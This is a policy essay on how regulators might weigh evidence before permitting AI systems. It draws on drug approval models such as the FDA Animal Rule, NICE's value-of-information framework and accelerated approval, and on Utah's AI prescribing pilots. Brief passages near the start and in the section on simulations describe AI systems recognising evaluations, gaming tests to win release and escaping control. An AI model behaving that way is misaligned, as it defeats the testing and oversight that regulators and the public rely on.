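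Anthropic now accepts part of Cohen's premise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't guarantee that it will always meet its own criteria for preventing sabotage by AI, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites research in which AI systems recognised evaluations and adjusted their behaviour. These findings make a clean test result less reassuring, though they don't show that an agent would try to take over.

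### The case that delay leaves people exposed

AI companies reply that refusing to build or release a system can also be dangerous, because somebody else will do it. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. In the current version, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

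No study can test this claim, because it would need to compare our world with one in which Anthropic pauses and its rivals don't. Every developer can make the same argument about the others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the change, favors honesty about these constraints over promises that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

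Regulators, unlike a single company, can restrict every developer in their jurisdiction at once. An argument against one company pausing alone is not an argument against such a restriction, and Anthropic itself recommends that third parties govern all the leading developers. Foreign competitors remain a problem, and regulators have to use forecasts rather than a trial to decide how much weight to give them.

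The claims about cyberattacks are more concrete. OpenAI wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that attackers "will not wait". It argued against limiting advanced models to very few partners and for "controlled acceleration", which means giving vetted defenders access quickly, with stronger checks for more powerful tools. In September, it promised $1 billion in support, mainly subsidised access, for defenders such as water utilities and community banks (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

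Anthropic began more cautiously. In April, it gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 more, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

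Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. In a wider count, the Cloud Security Alliance found that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing was fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic answers that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers, and that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixes.

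Both points are fair, but the number of flaws found is a surrogate outcome. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers would discover 50 of them. If maintainers fix 14% of the flaws at random, about the share fixed among Anthropic's 530, they fix only about 7 of those 50. The search could even increase the danger for a while, as Anthropic acknowledges, because models like Mythos make flaws quicker to exploit while fixes remain slow.

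Researchers could test part of this benefit with a waiting-list trial, in which OpenAI would choose at random which small water utilities get its model first. After three months, authorised testers would try to break into utilities in both groups. If they succeeded at 60% of the utilities still waiting and 40% of those with the model, about 95 utilities per group would be enough to detect the difference. Shared software would make the benefit harder to measure, because a fix made by one utility's supplier protects the others too. But a company that says defenders urgently need its model should be willing to find out how much it helps them.

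The trial couldn't show whether developing such models makes the whole internet safer, because attackers everywhere may eventually get similar tools. A good result also wouldn't justify building the agents that Cohen wants to ban. Defenders' need for help is a strong argument for giving them controlled access to models that already exist. A developer who uses the same argument for an agent that nobody can safely test would have to show that defenders need that agent and that a more limited one wouldn't be enough.

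### The Animal Rule

The United States has a rule for approving some drugs whose effectiveness can't ethically be tested in people. Researchers can't infect volunteers with anthrax, for example, and attacks are too rare and unpredictable for a field trial. FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* explains that since 2002 the agency has been able to accept evidence from animals instead. The rule covers only products against lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances, and only when no other route to approval is available.

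The FDA used it in December 2012 to approve raxibacumab, an antibody that treats inhaled anthrax. The drug shows how the four conditions work.

1. **A reasonably well-understood mechanism.** Scientists must know how the substance harms people and how the product prevents it. Anthrax bacteria release toxins, and raxibacumab stops those toxins from entering cells.
2. **Animals that predict the human response.** The effect must appear in more than one suitable species, unless scientists understand a single species well enough to rely on it alone. Researchers tested raxibacumab in rabbits and monkeys that had inhaled anthrax spores.
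3. **An outcome clearly related to the human benefit.** This is usually survival. At the chosen dose, 64% of the monkeys and 44% of the rabbits in one study survived, while every animal given a placebo died.
4. **Enough information to choose a human dose.** Researchers compared the levels of the drug in the animals' blood with the levels in human volunteers.

The rule lets animal studies replace human trials only as evidence that a drug works. The company still had to show that raxibacumab was acceptably safe in people, and it gave the drug to 326 healthy volunteers. After approval, a company must study the drug's benefit in people if an attack or accident makes that feasible and ethical. The FDA can restrict how doctors use the drug, and patients must be told that the evidence of benefit came only from animals.

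Animal tests can still be misleading. In 2018 the FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox, partly because it saved monkeys given lethal doses of the virus that causes mpox. In 2024 a randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo found that the drug healed patients' mpox lesions no faster than a placebo. The comparison isn't exact, since most of the patients, unlike the monkeys, would have survived without treatment. But anyone relying on the monkey results would probably have expected the drug to help the patients.

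### What could play the animal's part for AI?

Simulations, practice networks and military exercises are the obvious candidates. They let researchers stage attacks without harming anyone, but they meet the rule's conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Model that helps defenders fix software | Weapon that selects human targets | Highly capable long-term planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
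| Understood mechanism | Largely met: attackers can't use a flaw that no longer exists | Partly met: robots feel no fear, but how they misidentify people is less clear | Not met: nobody knows how to make one reliably safe |
| Tests that predict real results | Possible, if practice networks resemble real ones | Doubtful: actors and dummies don't behave like frightened civilians or a cunning enemy | Not met: the agent may recognise the test |
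| Outcome close to the benefit | Met if testers count break-ins, but not if they count flaws | Partly met: exercises can count mistaken attacks, but not extra wars | Not met: no simulation can show that the agent prevented a worse one |
| Right "dose" | Possible, if access and permissions match real use | Doubtful: commanders can change the rules of use in wartime | Not met: more freedom may change its behaviour |

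Tests on practice networks have so far not met the rule's conditions, even for cyber defence. Anthropic's May update reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, which shows how well the model attacks. To meet the conditions, researchers would have to give it to defenders and measure how many simulated attacks they stopped. They would also have to check that success on a practice network predicts success on real ones, and the equivalent check for a war would require fighting one.

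Simulations also have a weakness that animal studies don't, which is that the agent being tested might recognise the simulation and try to pass so that it will be released. Testing it in a second or third simulation won't help if it recognises those too.

The Animal Rule still requires direct evidence of safety, so even a perfect substitute for evidence of benefit wouldn't be enough for Cohen's agents. Researchers could give raxibacumab to a few hundred volunteers and stop if the drug made them ill. If an agent escaped control during its first real test, it would put everyone at risk, not only volunteers, and the researchers might be unable to stop it.

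## Choosing between refusal, research-only, conditional and full permission

Most AI systems pose a less stark choice than an agent that might escape during its first real test. Usually a regulator has some evidence of benefit, could get more, and has to decide how many people may use the system in the meantime. Health economists in Britain developed a method for making this decision about drugs and medical devices, and most of it applies to AI.

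### Claxton's framework for new treatments

NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to pay for, often has to judge a drug around the time it is licensed, when the evidence is thinnest. *Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) sets out when NICE should approve a drug, reject it, allow it "only in research" or grant "approval with research". The last two options closely match research-only and conditional permission.

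It might seem enough to approve anything that probably does more good than harm. The trouble is that approval can stop anyone from finding out whether it does. Once the health service pays for a treatment, the manufacturer has little reason to fund another trial, and doctors are unlikely to think it ethical to make some patients go without. Today's patients get the treatment sooner, but future patients may lose the evidence. Claxton and colleagues turn this trade-off into seven questions:

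1. On current evidence, is the treatment worth what it costs?
2. Would approval commit costs that nobody could recover later?
3. Does more research look worthwhile?
4. Could researchers still do it after approval?
5. Will time settle other uncertainties, such as the treatment's future price?
6. Would the research be worth more than it costs?
7. Would early approval be worth more than what it gives up?

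To answer the third question, analysts estimate the value of information, which is how much better the decision would turn out, on average, if they knew the truth before making it. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* estimated it for a device that repairs a bulge in the body's main artery. The device was probably not worth its price, but removing all uncertainty about it would have been worth £11.2 million over ten years, and 92% of that value came from two numbers about deaths from the operation. A regulator can use the same method to find which missing fact matters most before ordering a study.

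Nobody can recover money already spent on equipment and training, or undo harm already done to patients. Deploying AI can have other effects that are hard to reverse. A hospital that dismisses its night radiologists can't rehire them immediately if a regulator withdraws the software, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

These costs can change the decision even when the treatment looks good. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) concludes that a treatment must be worth its cost on average to get plain approval, but that this isn't sufficient. If approval would incur large costs that can't be recovered, research-only use can be better even when the research could continue after approval. A treatment that doesn't look worth its cost might still deserve approval with research if the missing evidence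 can come only from widespread use and is worth more than the expected loss.

*Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* found little sign of value-of-information analysis in NICE's decisions on cancer drugs, though the committees may have considered the same issues informally. A regulator can also work through the seven questions without a formal model, but a small calculation shows how much depends on the fourth.

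### A worked decision

Suppose a regulator believes that a system has a 60% chance of saving 200 lives a year and a 40% chance of costing 250. It is deciding for the next five years. With full permission and no study, the expected result is

0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 250 = 20 lives saved a year, or 100 over five years.

Now suppose a one-year study would show whether the system saves lives. If it does, everyone gets it for the remaining four years. If it doesn't, the regulator withdraws it and it causes no more deaths. The expected gain in each of those four years is 0.6 × 200 = 120 lives, or 480 in total.

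| Decision | Year 1 | Years 2–5 | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full permission, no study | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Research-only, for a tenth of people | 2 | 480 | 482 |
| Conditional, and the study and withdrawal both work | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Conditional, and either one fails | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Conditional permission beats research-only by 18 lives if everything goes to plan and loses by 382 if it doesn't. Let *q* be the chance that the study survives general release and that the regulator can still withdraw the system. Conditional permission is better only if

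500*q* + 100(1 − *q*) > 482, which means *q* > 95.5%.

A regulator would have to be almost certain that it would get its study and could remove a system people had come to rely on. Claxton and colleagues wrote in 2012 that NICE had no credible way to enforce a research condition, because people considered it unethical to remove a treatment only for lack of the required research.

The threshold falls when the study takes longer, because more people wait for a system that may help them. Conditional permission is preferable when *q* is above 73% if the study takes three years, and above 28% if it takes four. With a one-year study, full permission becomes preferable to research-only once the regulator puts the chance that the system saves lives at about 87%.

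If no study is possible, the choice is between full permission and refusal, and permission is better only if the chance of benefit exceeds 250 ÷ 450, or 55.6%. Five years of use would save an expected 100 lives if the chance is 60%, but lose an expected 125 if it is 50%. Nobody can estimate this chance for a new AI system to within a few percentage points, and developers may overestimate it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes in its economic model that developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society.

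The example assumes a perfect study and counts only lives. The first assumption does not matter much. If the study gave the right answer 90% of the time, the research-only total would fall to 394, still far above 100, and the threshold for conditional permission would move only slightly, to 94%.

A more serious problem is that the calculation counts only lives. By the same arithmetic, the study would be worth running even if the system had a 5% chance of saving lives. It would lose an expected 23 lives in the first year and save an expected 40 later. Hardly any informed expert would choose such a system for a patient, so the trial would violate clinical equipoise. The calculation also ignores who dies, which is a serious omission if the system saves its users by endangering other people.

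### When evidence comes only from use

The example also assumes that a tenth of the population is enough to reveal the truth. Economists who study AI regulation disagree about assumptions like this one, which explains much of their conflicting advice.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about risks as time passes, and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that only use reveals harms, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Under that assumption, even a regulator who expects net harm may want fast adoption. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of doing one unit of net harm every period and a 40% chance of doing one unit of net good. The first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But if that period reveals which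 kind of technology it is and the regulator can stop a harmful one, the second has an expected gain of 0.4. If nobody can reverse the adoption, the argument fails for this technology, and Gans agrees that caution is then justified.

His assumption would greatly change the worked decision. Suppose that studying a tenth of people had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a harmful system, and that the regulator learned nothing later. Research-only use would then save an expected 122 lives instead of 482, and conditional permission would be the best choice whenever *q* was above 5.5%.

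The regulator first needs to know whether a small study could find the harm. It can usually work this out with the sample-size formula, but a harm that takes ten years to appear needs a ten-year study, however many people take part.

Several models support an option between refusal and full permission. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy has two stages. The regulator first either allows release or requires a test on a limited group, then uses what it has learned to permit wider release or withdraw the system. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from waiting. It shows that when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or what it wants, the best worst-case guarantee comes from capping how fast the technology can expand and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. For a chatbot, this could mean an initial limit of 10,000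 users that rises only after a safety review.

A cap is useful only if the regulator might refuse to raise it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, cites a warning that deciding in stages preserves a real option only if there is a credible right to act, a limited loss and a meaningful choice later. A pilot that the company has promised to expand whatever happens meets none of these conditions. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which the regulator learns an activity's effects only after it starts and undoing it is costly.

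### Who should have to prove what

The worked decision gives equal weight to a death caused by the system and a death that the system would have prevented. Many people think the developer should have to meet a higher standard, but they disagree about why.

The precautionary principle is the usual starting point. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. That permits early action but doesn't require a ban on everything uncertain. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) treats the principle as placing the burden of proof on developers of general AI, who would have to show that its risks are manageable. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, describes a more demanding version in which a technology's promoters must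 also provide evidence of benefits that justify spreading it.

Critics reply that refusal also harms people. They can also object that the principle doesn't say when it applies. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this point about AI suffering, where precautions are supposed to begin above some probability, but deep uncertainty can prevent anyone from telling whether a system is above it. A regulator trying to decide whether a chance is above or below 55.6% has the same problem.

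The best approach is to reserve precautionary bans for very large harms and let developers meet the burden of proof in steps, beginning with a study. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) counts the US ban on cyclamate sweeteners as excessive and the US ban on thalidomide as a success. In the paper's model, a ban without proof of harm is efficient when the expected harm is very large but not when it is moderate. The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. A company that will be fined for any harm it uncovers, but can sell freely if it uncovers none, has no reason to look. Regulators may therefore need the power to ban without proof, even when the expected harm is small, to make companies investigate. The model mainly concerns products that are hard to modify, so it fits published model weights better than a chatbot that its maker updates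 every week.

Others would choose the option with the best expected result. *The Cost Effectiveness of Ecotherapy as a Healthcare Intervention* describes this as NICE's approach, in which expected value determines the funding decision and uncertainty matters for deciding whether to do more research. An advantage is that people harmed by delay count as much as people harmed by release. But a developer can change the result with a slightly optimistic estimate, as the gap between 60% and 55.6% shows. Supporters can answer that every other rule also relies on estimates but leaves them unstated. They can add that a proper calculation includes the value of learning, which is why research-only use scored 482 and immediate full release scored 100.

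A harder problem with expected value is that it adds up gains and losses to different people. Imagine a driverless car that saves 200 passengers a year but kills 50 more pedestrians than human drivers do. It saves 150 lives on balance, but the pedestrians didn't choose the car and get nothing from it. Guerreiro and colleagues' model similarly separates the harms people can avoid by not buying an AI from those caused by other people's use. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, warns that a deployment can seem efficient only because compensating its victims costs little, or because they have no right to compensation. It puts a price on ordinary mistakes, such as an erroneous refund, but sets fixed limits on severe harms, however valuable the task is.

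Taken literally, a ban on imposing risk for other people's benefit would outlaw ordinary driving. Refusing a safer car would also leave pedestrians exposed to human drivers. Defenders of the ban can answer both objections by requiring only that no group outside the system's users face more danger than it would without the system. The imagined car fails that test and its maker has to fix it, but a car that saves 150 passengers and 10 pedestrians passes.

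This limit fits well with the other two positions. A regulator can rule out any option that breaks the limit, choose among the rest by expected value, including the value of learning, and require the developer to supply the evidence because the developer has most of the data.

### The Validity Case

A 2026 proposal by Mukundan and colleagues sets out how to present that evidence for systems that draw conclusions about people. In one of their examples, an employer treats a prediction that an applicant will soon leave as proof of poor diligence. The proposal would require a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that a decision relies on. It must state the claim, show that the data measure the right thing, and identify what could undermine the conclusion. It must also explain why the evidence applies to these people in this setting and what use it justifies. The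 account must name who responds to challenges and list the changes that would require a fresh assessment.

An assessor then reaches one of four findings. The first two columns below come from the proposal, and the third is a synthesis that extends it to claims about benefits.

| Finding | Proposed response | Closest permission |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | Refusal |
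| The claim makes sense, but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on it | Refusal or research-only |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, with enforceable limits and monitoring | Conditional, or full for that use alone |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions | Withdrawal |

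The proposal sets no universal pass mark. The evidence needed depends on how severe the errors are, whom they affect, whether they are reversible and what alternatives exist. Where possible, assessors should choose the standard before testing begins. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) adds that someone other than the developer must set the acceptable failure rate, because no one can determine from a system's behaviour how much failure society should accept.

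Under the Validity Case, strong evidence on one point may not make up for a serious weakness on another. When several explanations remain possible, the assessor also asks whether the same action would be justified under each. In the worked decision, full permission is right if the system saves lives and badly wrong if it doesn't, whereas a closely monitored study is defensible either way.

Nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases lead to better decisions. Mukundan and colleagues say that the proposal itself needs testing, and that producing more documents would not count as success.

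### A graded standard

None of these sources specifies how much evidence each of the four permissions requires. The standard below combines their arguments with the evidence on trials and observational studies. No regulator has adopted or tested it.

| | Research-only | Conditional | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | A precise claim, a plausible mechanism, and some informed experts who would choose the system for these people | A comparison that outsiders have checked, with a benefit too large for likely errors to turn into harm | A trial that measured the harm itself, or an effect too large for any plausible bias, confirmed by an independent team |
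| Harm | No unresolved dangerous failure in simulations or a silent trial | No sign of increased harm in any identifiable group | Enough use to reveal rare and delayed harms |
| Control | Researchers can stop the study and return people to the comparator | The required study has begun, and the regulator can withdraw the system | More research is unlikely to change the decision |

A system that doesn't meet the requirements in the first column is refused. For any other system, each of five considerations limits how much permission it can get, and the strictest limit applies. This rule is used rather than adding up points because a point system would let a very large effect make up for data that nobody outside the company has seen.

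Claxton and colleagues, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all give weight to reversibility. The synthesis turns this into a rule that an application for conditional permission must meet the standard for full permission if the regulator couldn't withdraw the system before serious harm spread. Publishing a model's weights would always fall under this rule.

The regulator should count harm to outsiders separately and require that outsiders be no worse off than under the comparator. Adults who understand the uncertainty can accept more of it for themselves, but their consent means less if they first open the chatbot during a crisis.

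The tenfold rule proposed by Glasziou and colleagues can mark the top of a scale for effect size. With observational evidence alone, a reduction in harm of less than half (a rate ratio below 2) supports research-only permission. A ratio between 2 and 10 can support conditional permission if the study's design is sound, and only a larger ratio can support full permission. These cut-offs are rough. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, with a ratio of 5.6, falls in the middle band, which seems right because the fleet's effect on deaths has not yet been established.

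Evidence that only the developer has examined can justify research-only permission at most. Mukundan and colleagues ask for independent assessment when the consequences are severe or an institution's incentives make its own review hard to trust. Both conditions usually apply when a company says its product saves lives.

Finally, the regulator should consider whether the developer could have produced better evidence. A company with 200 million users that never ran a trial shouldn't get conditional permission just because no trial exists. Claxton and colleagues argue that a predictable policy encourages manufacturers to do the right research before launch. A large trial would give many patients access while it produced the answer, so making patients wait because a company was lazy is less unfair than it may seem. If better evidence was impossible, the regulator can accept the best available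 study for conditional permission. But it still has to account for that study's weaknesses, because a confounded study is no more accurate when a trial is impossible.

### One case under the standard

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical chatbot applies for full permission to offer version 4.2 to adults leaving psychiatric hospital after a suicide attempt. The company claims that the chatbot will reduce attempts by at least a fifth compared with a safety-planning app. It submits as evidence: a trial in which 400 moderately depressed adults improved, a simulation in which the chatbot handled almost every crisis well, and its own analysis of hospital records, which found 30% fewer attempts among users.

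The trial measured symptoms and enrolled no suicidal people, so it tested a different claim. The simulation is a reason to let a study begin, but real users may behave differently from scripted ones. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with chatbots and others with their normal resources. The chatbots did well when researchers tested them alone, but the people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their normal resources.

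The remaining evidence is the records, which show a 30% fall in attempts (a rate ratio of 0.70). If the study's error is within the range that Wang and colleagues found in most of their comparisons, a trial could find anything from a halving of attempts to no benefit. The E-value is only 2.2, so a hidden trait such as family support could plausibly explain the whole fall. Nobody outside the company has checked the data.

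The other considerations are mixed. The company can switch the chatbot off in a day, but some users would then need a person to turn to. Most of the risk falls on adults who can consent once they are stable. A trial of about 4,800 people could test the claim. If suicide researchers disagree about whether to add the chatbot to usual care, that trial is ethical and the company gets research-only permission.

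A trial that confirmed the claim would justify conditional permission for these patients and this version while the company looked for rarer harms. A rise in attempts would mean refusal.

The decision would be harder if a checked study of the records showed a 60% fall. An effect that large would allow conditional permission, but the company could still run a trial. The regulator would have to find out whether informed experts still disagreed. If they did, the trial should go ahead.

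The company could also apply separately to offer the chatbot to adults with moderate depression, the group its 400-person trial studied. This use might qualify for conditional permission if the trial used a fair comparator and outsiders confirmed the result. But some of those adults will become suicidal, and others will already be suicidal and hide it when they sign up. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on how people use a system, so the chatbot itself would have to recognise these users and connect them to a person who can help.

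## Setting conditions, monitoring and withdrawing permission

If the trial of the hypothetical chatbot succeeded, its maker could get conditional permission to offer it to adults leaving psychiatric hospital. Conditional permission is worth giving only if researchers finish the required study and the regulator can still take the system away. Both depend heavily on the terms the regulator sets at the start.

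### What the permission must contain

The terms should name a study and the date its results are due. They should also cap the number of users, require reports of harm, set a stopping rule and end the permission on a fixed date. Someone needs the power and staff to enforce them.

The chatbot's 4,800-person trial would leave one important question open. If 0.5% of these patients die by suicide within a year, each group of 2,400 would have only about 12 deaths, too few to show whether the chatbot changes the death rate. This invented specimen therefore requires a study of deaths:

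| Condition | Specimen terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Version 4.2, alongside usual care, for adults leaving psychiatric hospital after a suicide attempt. The regulator must approve any change to the model |
| Study | Eighty hospitals adopt the chatbot in random order during 2027 and 2028. A university team compares suicide deaths within a year among 20,000 patients at hospitals that have it and 20,000 at hospitals still waiting. Results are due on 31 March 2030 |
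| Cap | 10,000 new patients a year |
| Reports of harm | The company reports any suicide attempt or death within three days of learning of it. Hospitals send monthly counts straight to the regulator |
| Stopping rule | Enrolment stops if 65 of the first 10,000 patients die by suicide within a year of getting the chatbot |
| Late results | The company may not enrol new patients while results are overdue |
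| Expiry | 30 June 2030, unless the regulator grants a new permission |
| Enforcement | A named official can block new accounts within a day. The company pays in advance for the study and for clinicians to take over users' care |

The stopping rule's threshold of 65 deaths is a compromise between false alarms and missed harm. If the chatbot had no effect on deaths, the regulator would expect about 50 among the first 10,000 patients, and the total would reach 65 by chance only about 2% of the time. If the chatbot raised deaths by half, the total would reach 65 about 89% of the time. The regulator can check the running total every day without causing more false alarms, because the 2% covers the whole period. A data monitoring committee could recommend stopping sooner if the conversations contained dangerous advice.

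The rule is much less likely to detect smaller harms. It would detect a 20% rise in deaths only about 28% of the time, and the study wouldn't reliably detect one either, since that would take about 86,000 patients per group. The waiting hospitals are still useful as a comparison because the expected 50 deaths come from old records. If deaths rise at the waiting hospitals too, the chatbot probably isn't the cause.

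The penalty for late results is deliberately mild. A regulator may hesitate to take a chatbot away from thousands of patients over a university's six-month delay, but it can easily refuse to let new patients join.

### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

The FDA has long used a form of conditional permission called accelerated approval. It can approve a drug for an unmet medical need based on a surrogate outcome, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) checked how often the benefit was confirmed.

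Forty-six cancer drug approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials found that 20 of the drugs (43%) improved survival or quality of life and 19 (41%) didn't. The other seven had no results yet. Oncology Nursing News' *Less than half of recently approved cancer drugs show a clinical benefit* reported that 57% had no demonstrated benefit, which is correct only if it includes those seven.

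The FDA converted 29 of the 46 drugs to regular approval, although only 20 of the 46 had been shown to improve survival or quality of life, so at least nine were converted without that evidence. Liu and colleagues also looked at a larger set of 48 conversions and found that 29 relied on surrogate outcomes. Similarly, a chatbot provisionally approved because users report fewer suicidal thoughts might get full approval with more evidence about thoughts and none about suicide attempts.

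Confirmation was also slow. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22% of the 46 approvals ended in withdrawal and 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years. Between drugs approved in 2013 and those approved in 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, while the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. The fall in time to withdrawal may partly reflect shorter follow-up, because the 2017 drugs had been followed for less than 9.9 years.

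The record can help a regulator estimate *q*, the chance that a required study finishes and the regulator acts on the result. At best, the scheme worked for 30 of the 46 drugs (65%), counting the 20 with a confirmed benefit and the 10 that left the market. In the previous section's worked example, a regulator who expected to do no better than the FDA would choose research-only permission if a study could finish within three years.

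Supporters of accelerated approval can reply that people with untreatable cancers got 20 useful drugs sooner. Some of those patients would have died waiting. The argument is weaker for an AI system whose maker could run a large trial within a year.

Congress tightened the scheme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must set the conditions for the trial by the day of approval, and companies must report their progress about every six months. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the changes also let the agency withdraw a drug more quickly when a company doesn't meet its commitments. All 46 approvals came before the reform, so they can't show whether it has worked. For AI, the most useful of these changes is probably requiring the study to start before release.

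### Britain's early value assessments

In 2022 NICE introduced early value assessments for promising medical technology with little evidence behind it. NICE can recommend that hospitals use a product while its maker collects more evidence, or that they use it only in research.

In September 2023, NICE assessed AI software that helps doctors look for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays of people referred by their GP. It decided that the software needed more research before the health service adopted it. Hospitals that already had the software could keep using it, but only as part of an evaluation and with a clinician reviewing the X-rays. This exception shows that it is easier to delay a product's adoption than to withdraw it once it is in use.

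AI that helps urgent care staff find broken bones did better. In January 2025, NICE recommended four such products for use while their makers gathered evidence. The makers must confirm each year that this work is on track, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if it isn't. But NICE doesn't license medical devices, so withdrawing the guidance would not take the software off the market.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

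In October 2026, Utah let a company called Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a list of preapproved creams and other topical treatments. The pilot has three stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
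3. After that, a physician checks only a sample.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last stage as a weekly check of a sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, puts the sample at 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

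#### What 100 and 500 patients can rule out

The method that Kalra and Paddock applied to fatal crashes also works here. If none of *n* patients is harmed, the state can be 95% confident that the harm rate is no higher than roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500.

Those figures overstate the AI's safety, because physicians approve the first 100 prescriptions and should catch its worst mistakes. The AI prescribes alone only for the next 400 patients. If none of them reports an injury, we can rule out injury rates above about 0.75%. If only half of injured patients reported it, that limit would double to 1.5%.

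A rarer harm could easily go unseen. If one patient in 1,000 had a severe reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no severe reactions among 500 patients. Among 100,000 users, about 100 would have one.

The 95% agreement target is also less precise than it sounds. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Physicians also disagree with one another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate beside the rate between human reviewers, which makes the AI's rate much easier to interpret.

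The final stage will detect frequent mistakes but may miss occasional ones. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 200, five patients a month would get a dangerous prescription. A physician who checked a random 100 would have only a 39% chance of seeing any of them. Reviewing every reported side effect will catch more, but only after a patient has been hurt.

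These limits seem acceptable for acne creams because serious harm is unlikely and patients can stop using the cream. They would be harder to accept for riskier drugs. Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 191 drugs, including psychiatric medication. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Finding no harm in those 250 would rule out harm rates above 1.2% for that class. Counting each class separately is sensible, since safe renewals of one kind of drug are weak evidence that renewals of another are safe.

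#### What the pilot can't show about benefit

Nolla claims that its app helps people who would otherwise wait for a dermatologist or go without treatment, but none of the three stages has a comparison group. Acne changes by itself, and some users would have bought a cream from a pharmacy, so 500 satisfied patients wouldn't show how much the app had helped.

Nolla could have tested this with fewer people than the 500 it needs to reach the final stage. Suppose 55% of people who use the app have nearly clear skin after 12 weeks, compared with 40% of people who are left to find their own treatment. A waiting-list trial would need about 170 people per group to detect that difference. For most people with mild acne, a 12-week wait would be a minor inconvenience.

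The claim behind the Doctronic pilot is much bigger. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medication. After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But the state acknowledged in its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

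Checking safety before benefit makes the benefit harder to measure. Most patients don't have the AI at the start, so they can form a comparison group, but by the final phase many of the people who want it will already be using it.

#### Can Utah stop a pilot?

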